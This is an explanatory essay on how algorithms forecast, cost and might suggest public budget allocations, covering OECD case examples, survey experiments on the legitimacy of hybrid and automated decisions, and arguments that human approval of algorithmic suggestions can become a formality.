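# Algorithmic suggestions in public budgeting: hybrid decisions, automation bias and accountability

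## How algorithms take part in making public budgets

A public budget sets out what a government expects to collect over a period, usually a year, and how much each department, programme or locality may spend. In a democracy, ministers or a mayor propose a draft, and an elected parliament or council amends it and votes. Officials do most of the work before the vote. They estimate revenue, work out what policies will cost and examine departments' requests. They have used computers for this for decades. Newer software learns patterns from past data or drafts text in ordinary language, and some of it could also propose how to divide the money.

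An algorithmic suggestion proposes an allocation or a course of action, whereas a forecast only estimates what will happen. People disagree about how suggestions affect politicians' decisions. Some think it is sensible for software to suggest and politicians to decide. Critics answer that the politicians' approval can become a formality. A more basic objection is that a budget settles whose needs come first, so there is no correct allocation for an algorithm to find. Judging between these views requires knowing where algorithms could be used in making a budget and how far governments have used them.

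### The budget cycle

The budget cycle begins with a forecast. Economists in the finance ministry, or in an independent body that checks the government's figures, estimate growth, tax revenue and the cost of existing commitments, and the minister adopts a number. Machine learning (software that finds patterns in data without hand-written rules) is well suited to this work. Sweden's National Financial Management Authority has built a model of gross domestic product that, according to the OECD's *AI in public financial management*, outperforms the country's official forecasts from before the pandemic. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that compares its members' policies, and "public financial management" means planning, spending and accounting for public money. The Swedish model also shows how much each variable contributed to its result. This matters because a minister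 has to defend the revenue figure in public, and the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. Although the forecast contains no spending proposals, it determines how much money is available in the budget negotiations.

Departments and agencies then submit their requests. Their heads decide what to ask for, normally under ceilings set by the finance ministry, and an algorithm can estimate the costs. The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025) describes a model run by Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs that simulates the lifetime finances of each person the department supports. Officials use its outputs, which include yearly spending per beneficiary and the average number of years on benefits, to estimate what a policy change would cost.

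The executive then prepares its proposal. The finance minister and cabinet, or the mayor in a town, settle disputes between departments and put forward one draft. A suggested allocation would probably have its greatest effect at this stage, because everyone afterwards argues about changes to the draft. *Harnessing Emerging Digital Technologies toward a New Frontier of Public Financial Management* (Pattanayak, Rivero del Paso and colleagues, 2026), a technical note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes a possible role here for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little prompting. The agents would validate data, write reports, handle workflow approvals and eliminate "redundant layers of review". These tasks involve paperwork more than priorities, but eliminating a layer of review that seems redundant may take away an official's only chance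 to object.

The legislature amends the draft budget and votes on it. In many countries, members have little time and few staff for this, and the government must answer their amendments quickly. To keep up, France's finance ministry uses a large language model, a system trained on text that can draft and summarise in ordinary language. The OECD reports that during the debates on the 2024 budget, the model summarised 94 per cent of 5,400 amendments from the National Assembly's first reading in ten minutes, with an error rate between 5 and 10 per cent. If that rate is the share of summaries with errors, the ministry's staff received some 250 to 500 faulty summaries. The model makes no recommendations, but an official who reads the summary instead of the amendment depends on it to know what the deputy wanted.

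During budget execution, departments spend and the treasury releases the money. Elected politicians mostly leave decisions to officials, who decide case by case or let software decide. Georgia's finance ministry has developed a prototype for treasury payments with two channels. In the "green" channel, payment orders go through automatically while 42 machine-learning models check for anomalies. In the "red" channel, people scrutinise the high-risk orders, using software meant to improve their review.

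In the last stage of the budget cycle, an audit office examines the accounts after the year ends, and legislators decide what to do about its findings. Algorithms can search every transaction for irregularities, whereas auditors used to draw samples by hand. They can also put the accounts into a form that outsiders can compare. Brazil's National Treasury used to take 1,000 hours to sort the spending of states and municipalities into standard categories by hand. A machine-learning model now does it in eight hours, with an accuracy above 97 per cent.

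### Three arrangements for one decision

In human decision-making, politicians decide without an algorithm's suggestion. In hybrid decision-making, an algorithm suggests one or more decisions and politicians choose, amend or reject them. In fully automated decision-making, the algorithm's output takes effect without a human decision.

A town council might have €900,000 left to divide among roads, libraries and youth services, whose managers have requested a total of €1,150,000. Under human decision-making, the councillors read the requests, hear the managers, bargain and vote. Under the hybrid arrangement, they also receive a program's suggestion based on past spending, repair records and visitor numbers. They decide that it gives libraries too little and move €50,000 there from roads. Under full automation, the program's original figures enter the town's ledger on 1 January as the year's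 spending limits.

| Thousands of euros | Roads | Libraries | Youth services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' requests | 600 | 250 | 300 |
| Human: the council's vote | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Hybrid: the suggestion | 500 | 150 | 250 |
| Hybrid: the council's vote | 450 | 200 | 250 |
| Fully automated: the output | 500 | 150 | 250 |

If the hybrid council had approved the suggestion unchanged, its figures would match the automated ones exactly, but the minutes would still record a decision by elected councillors. Much of the dispute about hybrid decisions arises because nobody can tell from the figures whether councillors weighed the suggestion and agreed with it or approved it without considering it.

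Without the suggestion, these councillors would have given youth services €300,000. After seeing it, they argued about libraries and left youth services at the suggested €250,000. The example is invented and isn't evidence about real councils, but it shows that councillors can amend a suggestion and still be led by it.

People still shape fully automated decisions, because someone chose the data and the goal in advance for all later cases. Legislatures do this without any AI when they tie pensions to a price index. The danger is that a mistake in the rule affects every case before anyone checks. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, is the standard example. It recovered welfare payments rather than dividing a budget, and the OECD points out that it did not use AI, but it was fully automated. A program compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with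 an average taken from their annual tax records, treated any discrepancy as an overpayment, and sent out debt notices that no official had verified. People with irregular earnings failed the comparison. The scheme issued 470,000 incorrect notices, worth a total of €775 million, and recipients had to find old pay records to contest them.

### Predicting and prescribing

A predictive system estimates what will happen, such as next year's tax revenue, while a prescriptive system proposes what to do, such as how much to give each department. In explaining the distinction to finance ministries, the OECD gives the example of a prescriptive system that would "suggest optimal budget allocations".

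The step from one to the other is larger than it looks. Say the town's program estimates that another €50,000 would either repair 40 potholes or keep a library open on Saturdays. Both estimates are predictions, and a year later anyone can check them. To recommend one of the two, the program needs a rate of exchange between potholes and Saturdays. In symbols, a prescriptive system of the textbook kind looks for the amounts x₁, x₂, … that make

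w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + …

as large as possible, while the amounts add up to the money available. Each f is a prediction of what a sum will achieve in one department. Each w is a weight, and expresses how much that achievement is worth compared with the others. Data bear on the f's. The w's have to come from somewhere else. Politicians can state them, or a programmer can pick them. A system can also infer them from earlier budgets, in which case it hands the council its predecessors' preferences in the form of advice. A large language model that someone asks for a draft budget produces an allocation without any stated weights at all, so a politician who wants to dispute them has nothing definite to dispute.

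In practice, the line between prediction and recommendation blurs. Every minister who reads a prediction that a hospital will run out of money by October will understand that the hospital needs more funding, even though the prediction strictly contains no proposal. It therefore helps to look at what a system shows someone, and what that person then has to decide, before trusting its label.

### How people go wrong with advice from machines

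Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A councillor makes the first error by voting for a library cut the program suggested despite having the librarian's figures, which show full reading rooms. The council makes the second error if no councillor asks about the town's footbridge because the program has no data on it. The second error is harder to notice because there is no wrong output to point to.

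Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. For example, a councillor who has long wanted to shrink the libraries might cite the program as neutral proof when it suggests cutting their budget, but call it a crude tool when it suggests hiring more youth workers. The suggestion then changes no opinions, but it makes one side of the argument seem more authoritative.

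Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than their own judgement. One can check this for revenue forecasts by comparing the estimates with actual revenue. It is much less clear what would make one budget allocation better than another. A council that overrules a suggested allocation may be averse to algorithms, or it may care more about libraries, for example, than the people who set the algorithm's weights did.

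### What governments use now

Finance ministries have been cautious about prescriptive systems, which recommend actions. The OECD finds that ministries put task automation and prediction first, and it describes AI in this field as an assistant for small repetitive jobs and an adviser that analyses data to support officials' own analysis. *Public financial management*, a shorter OECD overview, lists prescriptive systems as untapped potential. These findings rest largely on discussions at OECD meetings, and the OECD itself calls the evidence on results anecdotal, so they show the general trend more reliably than its scale.

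About 23 per cent of budget and accounting departments in OECD member countries used AI or robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed clerical steps), according to 2022 survey data cited by Pattanayak and colleagues. A majority were considering it. The survey counted the two technologies together, so the share using anything that learns from data was probably smaller. It also predates the spread of large language models, so the overall share must be higher by now.

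More recent testimony suggests that AI has spread among finance ministries without being put to more ambitious uses. The Global Government Forum's *Future of the finance ministry* (2026) draws on interviews with ten senior figures from finance ministries, including those of Singapore, Argentina, Estonia and the Netherlands. All of their ministries had at least begun to experiment with AI, mostly for minutes, presentations, summaries and background research, and the interviewees repeatedly raised confidentiality as the obstacle. One unnamed country has a "Budget Bot" that brings together historical data to improve advice on fiscal policy. Ten interviews is a small sample, but the Budget Bot is about the most ambitious use in the published account of them, even though Microsoft, a partner in the study, sells such tools and had good reason to want bolder examples.

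France's public finance directorate (DGFiP) runs an early-warning system for municipalities in financial trouble. The system first used an algorithm that scored each municipality on past tax and financial data. DGFiP later trained a predictive model on four years of data to forecast the fifth, and added a technique that groups municipalities with similar finances. In a 2022 trial on 2,500 municipalities, the model identified about 1,000 (around 40 per cent) as facing difficulties. The older algorithm had missed roughly 170 of these (about 17 per cent). The model also classed around 35 per cent of municipalities as having temporary difficulties.

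The decision-maker therefore receives a warning about a named municipality. DGFiP's staff follow up with financial advice and help with corrective measures, and the local council still votes on its own budget. The system does not recommend which services to cut. A warning can still influence a council, particularly when it comes from the state and is accompanied by a human adviser. The OECD's description of the trial does not report how many of the 170 extra municipalities later got into difficulty. That figure would help, because a model can always find more cases by issuing more warnings.

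South Korea's dBrain+, in operation since 2022, is far larger. The national government uses this financial management system for budgeting, fund management, debt oversight and performance evaluation. It connects 63 systems from 46 institutions, including the tax service, the procurement service and the central bank. One module, KORAHS (Korea Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning), uses AI to analyse economic and fiscal data in real time and look for risks. It gives officials risk signals and numerical indicators. These are measurements, although the OECD's description of them as support for "optimal decision-making on fiscal policies and public spending" sounds prescriptive. Officials and politicians still decide how much money each ministry gets.

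The closest approach to a prescriptive system reported in 2026 is a World Bank design for helping governments choose public investments such as roads, dams and hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Better Public Investment Outcomes* (Kaiser, 2026), a presentation to budget officials in Paris that February, describes one AI agent directing a team of specialised agents. The agents draw on international good practice, the country's own investment policies and project data. The design follows a project from its first concept through feasibility studies to selection and implementation. Its intended users include finance ministries, the bodies that propose projects, outside consultants and lenders.

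Kaiser rightly notes that governments pay consultants for cost-benefit analyses, but the consultants keep the spreadsheets, so the finance ministry cannot test the results. An agent that could examine such an analysis in detail would help the officials who have to judge it. At the selection stage, however, having a system rank projects already amounts to letting it propose where money should go. The diagram includes a "Human Guidance & Validation" label, but the label does not specify who validates or how much time they get. Kaiser's examples are demonstrations and prototypes, with no results from a ministry that has chosen its projects this way.

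Systems that propose whole allocations to politicians have almost no documented use. The OECD cites academic work by Valle-Cruz, Fernandez-Cortez and Gil-Garcia (2022) on how AI might reconcile conflicting spending objectives and shift allocations when the economy changes unexpectedly, but has found no case of this in use. Research on the wider subject is plentiful. *Artificial Intelligence In Public Financial Management* (Toledo, 2026), a preprint, reviews 72 studies of AI in budgeting, procurement and expenditure monitoring, though the number of studies does not indicate how many systems are in use. The IMF (2026) advises governments to begin with pilots and to buy a technology only where it addresses a specific problem.

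The record may miss informal use, such as a budget officer or councillor asking an ordinary chatbot for a draft allocation. No ministry's list of projects would include this, and it leaves no data, however common it is. For now, anyone studying how politicians treat an algorithm's suggestions must rely mostly on experiments and on other public decisions where officials already work with algorithmic advice.

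## The case for algorithms that suggest and politicians who decide

Supporters of hybrid decision-making hold that algorithms and politicians are good at different parts of making a budget. A program can work through every repair record, benefit claim and past account, which no councillor has time to do, but only councillors have a mandate from voters, who can remove them at the next election. As long as the program only makes suggestions and the council can amend or refuse them, supporters argue, the town gets more use out of its data and the decision stays as democratic as it was.

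### What the algorithm and the politician contribute

The claim about data is the easiest to accept, because politicians already depend on other people's summaries of material they cannot read in full. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, a study of public attitudes to AI in parliaments, report that proponents expect AI to analyse large volumes of bills and amendments, simulate the effects of policies and help members cope with too much information. Simulation probably matters most for a budget. If councillors can see within minutes how moving €50,000 would affect roads and libraries, they can compare twenty allocations in an evening, whereas the finance office might once have costed two.

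Algorithms can also improve an allocation when everyone agrees on the goal. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, cite Bansak and colleagues (2018), who estimated that placing refugees by algorithm could raise their employment rates by 40 to 70 per cent compared with placement by people. Employment is a single, measurable goal, but a budget serves many goals, so the estimate supports using an algorithm to rank school roofs for repair more than using one to divide money between schools and roads.

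The politician's role is to decide what matters, which data cannot settle. Under the hybrid arrangement, politicians can set the program's weights before it runs and vote against its suggestion afterwards if it conflicts with their own judgement or their voters'. Pickering and colleagues add that a parliament's standing depends on visible representation and scrutiny as well as on results, so constituents need to be able to trace a decision back to a responsible person.

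The argument depends on the council's power to amend or veto the program's suggestions. If the program leaves out the footbridge or undervalues the libraries, the council can correct it before any money is spent. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, nobody checked the debt notices before they went out. Councillors do not need to understand the program completely to overrule it, just as they do not need to be engineers to reject a bridge. But they do need to examine the suggestions closely enough to notice mistakes, and critics doubt that busy politicians will.

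### Three forms of human oversight

People can oversee an algorithm without approving each of its outputs. The European Union's expert group on AI distinguished three forms of oversight in its ethics guidelines, which it delivered in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). ERA Portal Austria's short summary, *AI Ethics Guidelines*, lists them under the "human agency and oversight" requirement: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

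With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. In the town, this means councillors vote on each year's suggestion before it takes effect. The expert group conceded that such intervention is often neither possible nor desirable. A council that passes one budget a year could work this way, though a treasury that handles millions of payments hardly could.

Putting a human on the loop comes close to full automation. People can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it once it runs. For example, the council might approve the system's goals and data in the spring and then let it release money to departments every month, while a finance officer watches the figures and steps in if something looks odd.

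A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society and the economy, and decides whether, when and how to use it. A council in this role could limit the program to road repairs, reserve the right to override it, or cancel the contract.

Hybrid budgeting lets politicians vote on an algorithm's suggestions, but it doesn't necessarily give them control of the algorithm. A council may vote on every suggestion from a program that the national finance ministry requires it to use and whose goals the councillors never chose. Anyone who defends hybrid budgeting because politicians supply the values should therefore want them to control the system as well as vote on its output.

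### How citizens rated the three arrangements

Starke and Lünich tested how citizens see human, hybrid and fully automated decisions about the EU's annual budget. They measured legitimacy, which in this research means regarding a way of governing as proper and worth supporting. Citizens may accept a decision because they had a say, for instance through elections or public debate (input legitimacy), because the process was fair (throughput legitimacy), or because the results are good (output legitimacy). A resident whose library has lost money might accept the council's vote because she spoke at the hearing, because the council treated every service by the same rules, or because the town's roads improved.

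In April 2019, the researchers invited 3,000 members of a German online panel of unpaid volunteers. Of these, 612 completed the questionnaire. The researchers removed 14 who failed an attention check and 26 who answered too fast, which left 572.

Each respondent read about 250 words on how the EU divides its budget, with a pie chart of the actual allocation. Only the closing paragraph differed. In it, 182 people read that EU politicians made the decisions alone, as they do now; 204 read that an AI system made them alone; and 186 read that an AI system suggested decisions and politicians then passed them. All three groups therefore judged the same allocation.

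Respondents then rated statements from 1 to 5. For input legitimacy, they judged whether all citizens could take part and whether people like them could voice opinions and influence the process. For throughput legitimacy, they judged whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Starke and Lünich split output legitimacy into two measures. "Goal attainment" was the respondent's belief that the process could achieve four EU aims, such as better transport links and environmental protection. "Decision favourability" combined acceptance of, agreement with and satisfaction with the decision.

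The table shows the differences between the arrangements on these measures. A minus sign means the arrangement named first scored lower. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large occurring by chance if people really rated both arrangements equally. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a difference.

| Measure | Hybrid compared with politicians alone | Automated compared with politicians alone | Automated compared with hybrid |
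|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.262 (p = 0.011) | −0.494 (p < 0.001) | −0.232 (p = 0.009) |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.070 (p = 0.481) | −0.346 (p < 0.001) | −0.276 (p = 0.004) |
| Goal attainment | −0.083 (p = 0.383) | −0.223 (p = 0.014) | −0.140 (p = 0.151) |
| Decision favourability | +0.025 (p = 0.809) | −0.347 (p < 0.001) | −0.372 (p < 0.001) |

The article misplaces the decimals in two of these differences, printing −0.014 for the last figure on goal attainment and −0.25 for the first on favourability. The values here follow from its other figures. The article's text also swaps two verdicts on throughput legitimacy, claiming support for the hypothesis that politicians alone would outscore the hybrid and rejecting the hypothesis that the hybrid would outscore automation, although the reported differences indicate the opposite in both cases.

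Respondents thus saw the EU as having somewhat less input legitimacy under the hybrid arrangement than under the existing process, with no detectable loss on the other measures. Input legitimacy was already low, as the existing process averaged only 1.90 out of 5. Full automation scored lowest on every measure, though its gap with the hybrid on goal attainment could easily be due to chance.

These results support hybrid decisions over automated ones more clearly than over human ones. Starke and Lünich had expected respondents to think that politicians would get better results with an algorithm than without one. Respondents did not think so, even though they had read that the AI system used all available data to deliver "optimal results". Supporters of hybrid decisions therefore cannot count on voters to expect an algorithm to improve budgets. The budgets would actually have to be better,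 which the experiment could not test because it held the allocation constant.

The lack of a detectable difference also does not prove that people regard hybrid and human decisions as equally fair. The p-value for throughput legitimacy is compatible with the hybrid truly scoring about a quarter of a point lower than human decisions, or an eighth of a point higher. The lower score would be as large a loss as the hybrid's loss on input legitimacy.

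To check that they had understood the texts, respondents rated how automated the process was. The average was 2.11 for politicians alone, 4.16 for the hybrid and 4.52 for full automation. Respondents saw the hybrid as nearly as automated as the system that decided alone but about as fair as the all-human process, so the politicians' final vote evidently mattered a lot to how fair they found it.

Starke and Lünich suggest that people accept the hybrid because politicians can modify or overrule the algorithm. That is plausible, but they did not vary how much power the politicians had. In their text, the politicians passed what the system suggested. A version in which the politicians visibly rewrote the suggestion might have scored higher, or lower if the changes looked like favouritism.

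The larger limit is that the study measured perception. In the hybrid version, the politicians ended up with exactly the allocation that the AI system produced when it decided alone, yet respondents still gave credit for the vote. This shows that a politician's presence reassures people, but not that the politician controls the result, because citizens who read a short description cannot know whether she examined the suggestion or signed it unread. Starke and Lünich warn that voters may reject a system that works well and fairly. By the same reasoning, voters may accept one in which human control is only a formality.

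The sample also limits how far the findings apply. All respondents came from a German panel, and almost 60 per cent had a tertiary education. They answered in 2019, when few people had used an AI system that could draft a budget speech.

### What later studies add

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) again compared human and hybrid decisions, with a larger sample and a more concrete case. In July and August 2022 they surveyed 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education, about where to put onshore wind turbines. In the hybrid version, an AI system proposed sites using technical and geographical data, local demographics and indicators of how far residents would accept turbines. In the human version, a citizens' council proposed the sites. In both versions, a regional authority had to approve the proposals.

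Some respondents also read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, describing energy as a weapon. The researchers tested whether a sense of threat would make people more willing to accept AI, as people sometimes accept unusual measures in an emergency, or keener to keep a responsible human in charge. They found no significant effect in either direction. The human process scored slightly higher on input legitimacy, and they detected no difference on throughput or output legitimacy.

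This matches the pattern in the EU budget study, but supports it less strongly than it appears to. A citizens' council exists to let residents take part, so the small advantage on input legitimacy may reflect the council as much as the absence of AI. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not isolate the effect of AI. Respondents also noticed only a modest contrast between the versions. They rated technology's role at about 3.6 out of 5 with the AI system and 3.2 without it, and such a small difference is unlikely to change their verdict. Finally, a regulatory authority made the final decision in this study, whereas elected politicians vote on a budget.

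People are less enthusiastic when surveys ask them directly whether they want AI in politics. Pickering and colleagues surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

| Use of AI | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
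| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

People in both countries preferred AI as an assistant to AI as a replacement, as supporters of hybrid decisions would predict. But both averages for assistance fall below the midpoint of 3, even though the question described assistance as leading to "better decisions". Almost half of the British respondents did not support assistance at all, and nearly four in five said the same of letting AI decide. A German survey that Lünich and colleagues cite found that only about 15 per cent favoured using AI in political decisions.

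This reluctance is consistent with the experiments. Starke and Lünich asked people to judge one described process and compared their ratings with those other people gave the EU's existing process. Pickering and colleagues asked people about their support in general. Someone can find a hybrid process no worse than the current one and still see no reason to want it.

In both countries, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI assist members of parliament. But in the UK, trust in government had no clear relationship with support for AI making the decisions itself. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a human veto reassures people who trust whoever holds it. A resident who thinks the council is corrupt is unlikely to be reassured by its right to amend an algorithm's suggestions.

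### The case for letting the algorithm decide more

Some residents may see politicians as the problem that an algorithm should solve. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey by Rubio and Lastra in which 25 per cent of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Support ranged from 19 per cent in Portugal to 43 per cent in the Netherlands.

The main argument for letting algorithms decide, rather than only suggest, is impartiality. A politician can favour her own district and then find a respectable principle to justify it. An algorithm applies the same rules whoever benefits, and if it learns from many people's judgements, it does not depend on one person's quirks. On this view, a human veto is a weakness, because it lets politicians reintroduce favouritism after the program has produced an impartial allocation. The argument assumes that the rules are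 fair, but rules learned from past budgets can reproduce old favouritism.

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) tested whether people who stand to gain or lose from a decision prefer an algorithm, and whether impartiality is the reason. The online experiment had 212 participants, nearly all of them students, from the University of Hamburg's volunteer pool. Most earned tokens in three ways: by luck in a coin toss, by effort in counting zeros, and by talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. Each token was worth between 1 and 6 cents, but participants didn't learn the exact value until the end. The researchers then paired the players and told them that a person or an algorithm would redistribute each pair's tokens.

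Each player chose between a human and an algorithm for this job. If the two players disagreed, the decision-maker was picked at random. The human was an anonymous participant who received a flat fee and an instruction to make a fair decision. The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people in the UK and Germany had said what they thought a fair redistribution would be, and it chose each option with a probability equal to the share of people who had chosen it. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76.48 per cent of those surveyed had left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with that probability. The players knew that the algorithm followed survey answers, but not how it turned them into a decision.

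To make bias possible, the researchers had asked everyone at the start which of two paintings they preferred. In one version, the players and the human decision-maker learned one another's choices, so the human could favour players with the same taste. In the other, the choices stayed secret.

Players chose the algorithm in 63.25 per cent of cases when the choices of painting were secret and in 63.89 per cent when they were known. The possibility of human bias therefore made almost no difference to whom they picked. Players did notice the risk, because they rated the eventual decisions lower when the paintings were known. A shared taste in paintings is a mild source of bias compared with party loyalty, so voters might still turn to an algorithm to escape partisan politicians.

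After the redistribution, the players rated each decision on seven-point scales. Although they had chosen the algorithm, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher for both satisfaction and fairness, once the researchers accounted for what the players had gained or lost.

Inconsistent decisions lowered the fairness ratings far more. A decision-maker can follow one of several principles, such as giving everyone the same or letting people keep what they earned by effort, and players tolerated principles other than their own. But when a decision fitted no recognised principle, for instance because it redistributed what one player had earned by effort but not what the other had won in the coin toss, its rating fell by 1.38 points. The algorithm made such decisions 13 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the humans, because it treated each kind of token separately.

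Chugunova and Luhan conclude that a more consistent algorithm would probably overcome the lower satisfaction. Their figures only partly support this. A consistent algorithm would avoid the large penalty for incoherent decisions, but humans still had an advantage of a quarter of a point after Chugunova and Luhan allowed for that penalty. Anyone reusing the exact figures should check the correction printed directly after the article in Public Choice (2025).

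### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Respondents in Starke and Lünich's EU budget study rated full automation lowest, whereas most players in Chugunova and Luhan's Hamburg study chose an algorithm. The findings differ less when only ratings are compared. Starke and Lünich's respondents preferred the human version when they rated a decision and how it was made. Chugunova and Luhan's players also rated the human version higher, though by a smaller margin. They favoured the algorithm only when choosing in advance, an option Starke and Lünich did not offer.

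The human alternative also differed. EU politicians scored low on participation, but they hold office under public rules, and parties and voters can hold them to account. The human in Hamburg was an unknown fellow participant whom nobody had elected or could question. People may therefore prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still prefer a politician to an algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan considered whether players wanted to avoid the risk of depending on one individual, but found that willingness to take risks did not predict the choice, a result they regard as only suggestive. They also speculate that players may have liked a procedure that treats all cases alike.

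The two algorithms also had different sources of authority. Players in Hamburg knew that their algorithm followed what several hundred people considered fair. The EU respondents learned only that the AI system would use all available data, not whose priorities it would serve. Only the Hamburg algorithm therefore had something like a mandate, which seems the most likely explanation of the difference, although neither experiment tested it.

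Neither study shows that people would rather have an algorithm decide a whole budget than have politicians decide it with the algorithm's advice. Chugunova and Luhan left out the hybrid option to get a clear comparison between human and machine, and their experiment involved dividing only a few euros between two players. They do show that an algorithm can win support when people know whose values it applies. A town could try to copy this by surveying residents and programming their answers as weights. Supporters of the hybrid arrangement would reply that the town already elects councillors to settle those weights, and that residents can argue with a councillor about them.

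## The case that human approval can become a formality

A council can vote on an algorithm's suggestion without really deciding anything. Suppose councillors pass the suggested figures unchanged, in five minutes at the end of a long meeting. The decision is formally hybrid, but it may be no different in practice from a fully automated one.

The council's approval was a formality if it would have passed a bad suggestion just as readily, such as one the program had based on ten-year-old visitor numbers. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

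### Green's survey of oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a program's advice to release a defendant.

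Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict government decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm. Ten of those 14 concern risk-scoring tools used by American criminal courts and child-protection services. The other seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that the overseer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information.

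Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following academic and press discussion, and he included the American tools because they were controversial. His counts are therefore a better description of his collection than of the world's laws. But his argument depends on whether people can do what the documents expect of them, and he thinks they mostly cannot.

Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade because any nominal human involvement satisfies the wording. An agency therefore has a reason to add an official who signs everything. Many of these laws also let people request a human review afterwards, but that puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom will not know they can ask.

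Discretion does not solve the problem, because people are poor at telling good outputs from bad ones. Green cites London police who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite error, overriding advice to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their tool's errors, and experiments on deference have given more mixed results than Green's summary suggests.

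He is no more hopeful about "meaningful" oversight. Most judges and caseworkers already have the authority to disagree with the algorithm. Explanations can make people trust an output more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Engineers have known about the underlying problem for decades. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making the predictions themselves.

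Not all of this evidence applies to budgets, because a council that overrides a suggestion may be acting on different priorities rather than making a mistake. Green's findings about inattention and misplaced trust apply to councillors more readily than his findings about bad overrides do.

### How oversight rules can protect a bad system

Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight does harm, because it shields from criticism systems that governments should fix or abandon. Austria's Public Employment Service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. When critics pointed to its limitations, the agency described it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. An agency can make both arguments at once, and the staff overseeing the algorithm tend to get the blame when something goes wrong.

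Green finds a similar contradiction in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the program when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may, the court needed to ask whether the program was good enough. A mayor would have the same problem after buying a budgeting program because it will divide money better and then assuring residents that it will not affect the council's decisions.

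Green therefore wants governments to examine the algorithm before they rely on anyone to correct it. If officials would have to override it often because it is inaccurate or ignores something essential, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. Even perfect oversight would not always be enough for him, because it could make an unjust system harder to oppose. For instance, facial recognition still expands surveillance when it becomes more accurate.

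### Institutional oversight

Green proposes a two-stage process in place of a general rule that a human must approve each output. An agency first writes a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. In the report, the agency must show that the use does not cross any "red line", such as violating basic rights. It must also consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm has passed rigorous and transparent tests of accuracy and fairness. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must test whether they can, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who will use it. It must also plan to keep monitoring those officials afterwards.

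The public or a democratically accountable body then reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The ordinance requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want and discuss it at an open meeting before the city council accepts or rejects it.

A revenue forecast would meet these criteria more easily than a suggested allocation. Green thinks machine learning may suit pure prediction problems, but not decisions in which officials must balance predictions against other considerations. He thinks people should by default make highly discretionary decisions without an algorithm, and involve one only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps. A finance ministry would struggle to supply that research today because there are so few documented cases of suggested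 allocations.

His proposal also relies on the kind of body whose approval is in doubt. If councillors cannot examine a suggested budget properly, they might also approve the report on the program without reading it. Still, reviewing the program is more manageable, because the council could do it once, outside the budget season, with a document written for the purpose. This is close to what the EU's expert group called "human in command", and it gives councillors a say in the program's goals before they see its figures.

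### How a budget vote becomes a formality

Green wrote about judges, police officers and caseworkers, and his evidence does not cover legislators. Applying his argument to a budget means asking what would stop a councillor from correcting a bad suggestion. A councillor in the invented town might, for example, suspect that the program's suggestion of €150,000 for the libraries is too low.

Her first difficulty is that the draft budget runs to several hundred pages. A table at the front sets out the program's suggestion, and she reads that and the pages on libraries. The footbridge is missing from the program's data and therefore from the table, but she would learn that only by comparing the table with the maintenance records in an annex.

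She also has only ten days left. To give the libraries another €50,000, she has to take it from elsewhere in the €900,000, explain what roads or youth services would lose, and get help from officials who are busy finishing the budget. The program's figures already add up, and the council can pass them with one show of hands.

The gap in expertise then weakens her case. The program might count borrowed books but not the people who come to read or use the computers. If she knew this, she could explain why its figure is too low. But the finance officer may not know either, and the supplier may treat the program's workings as confidential. She can only tell her colleagues that she disagrees, and her opinion sounds weak against a calculation.

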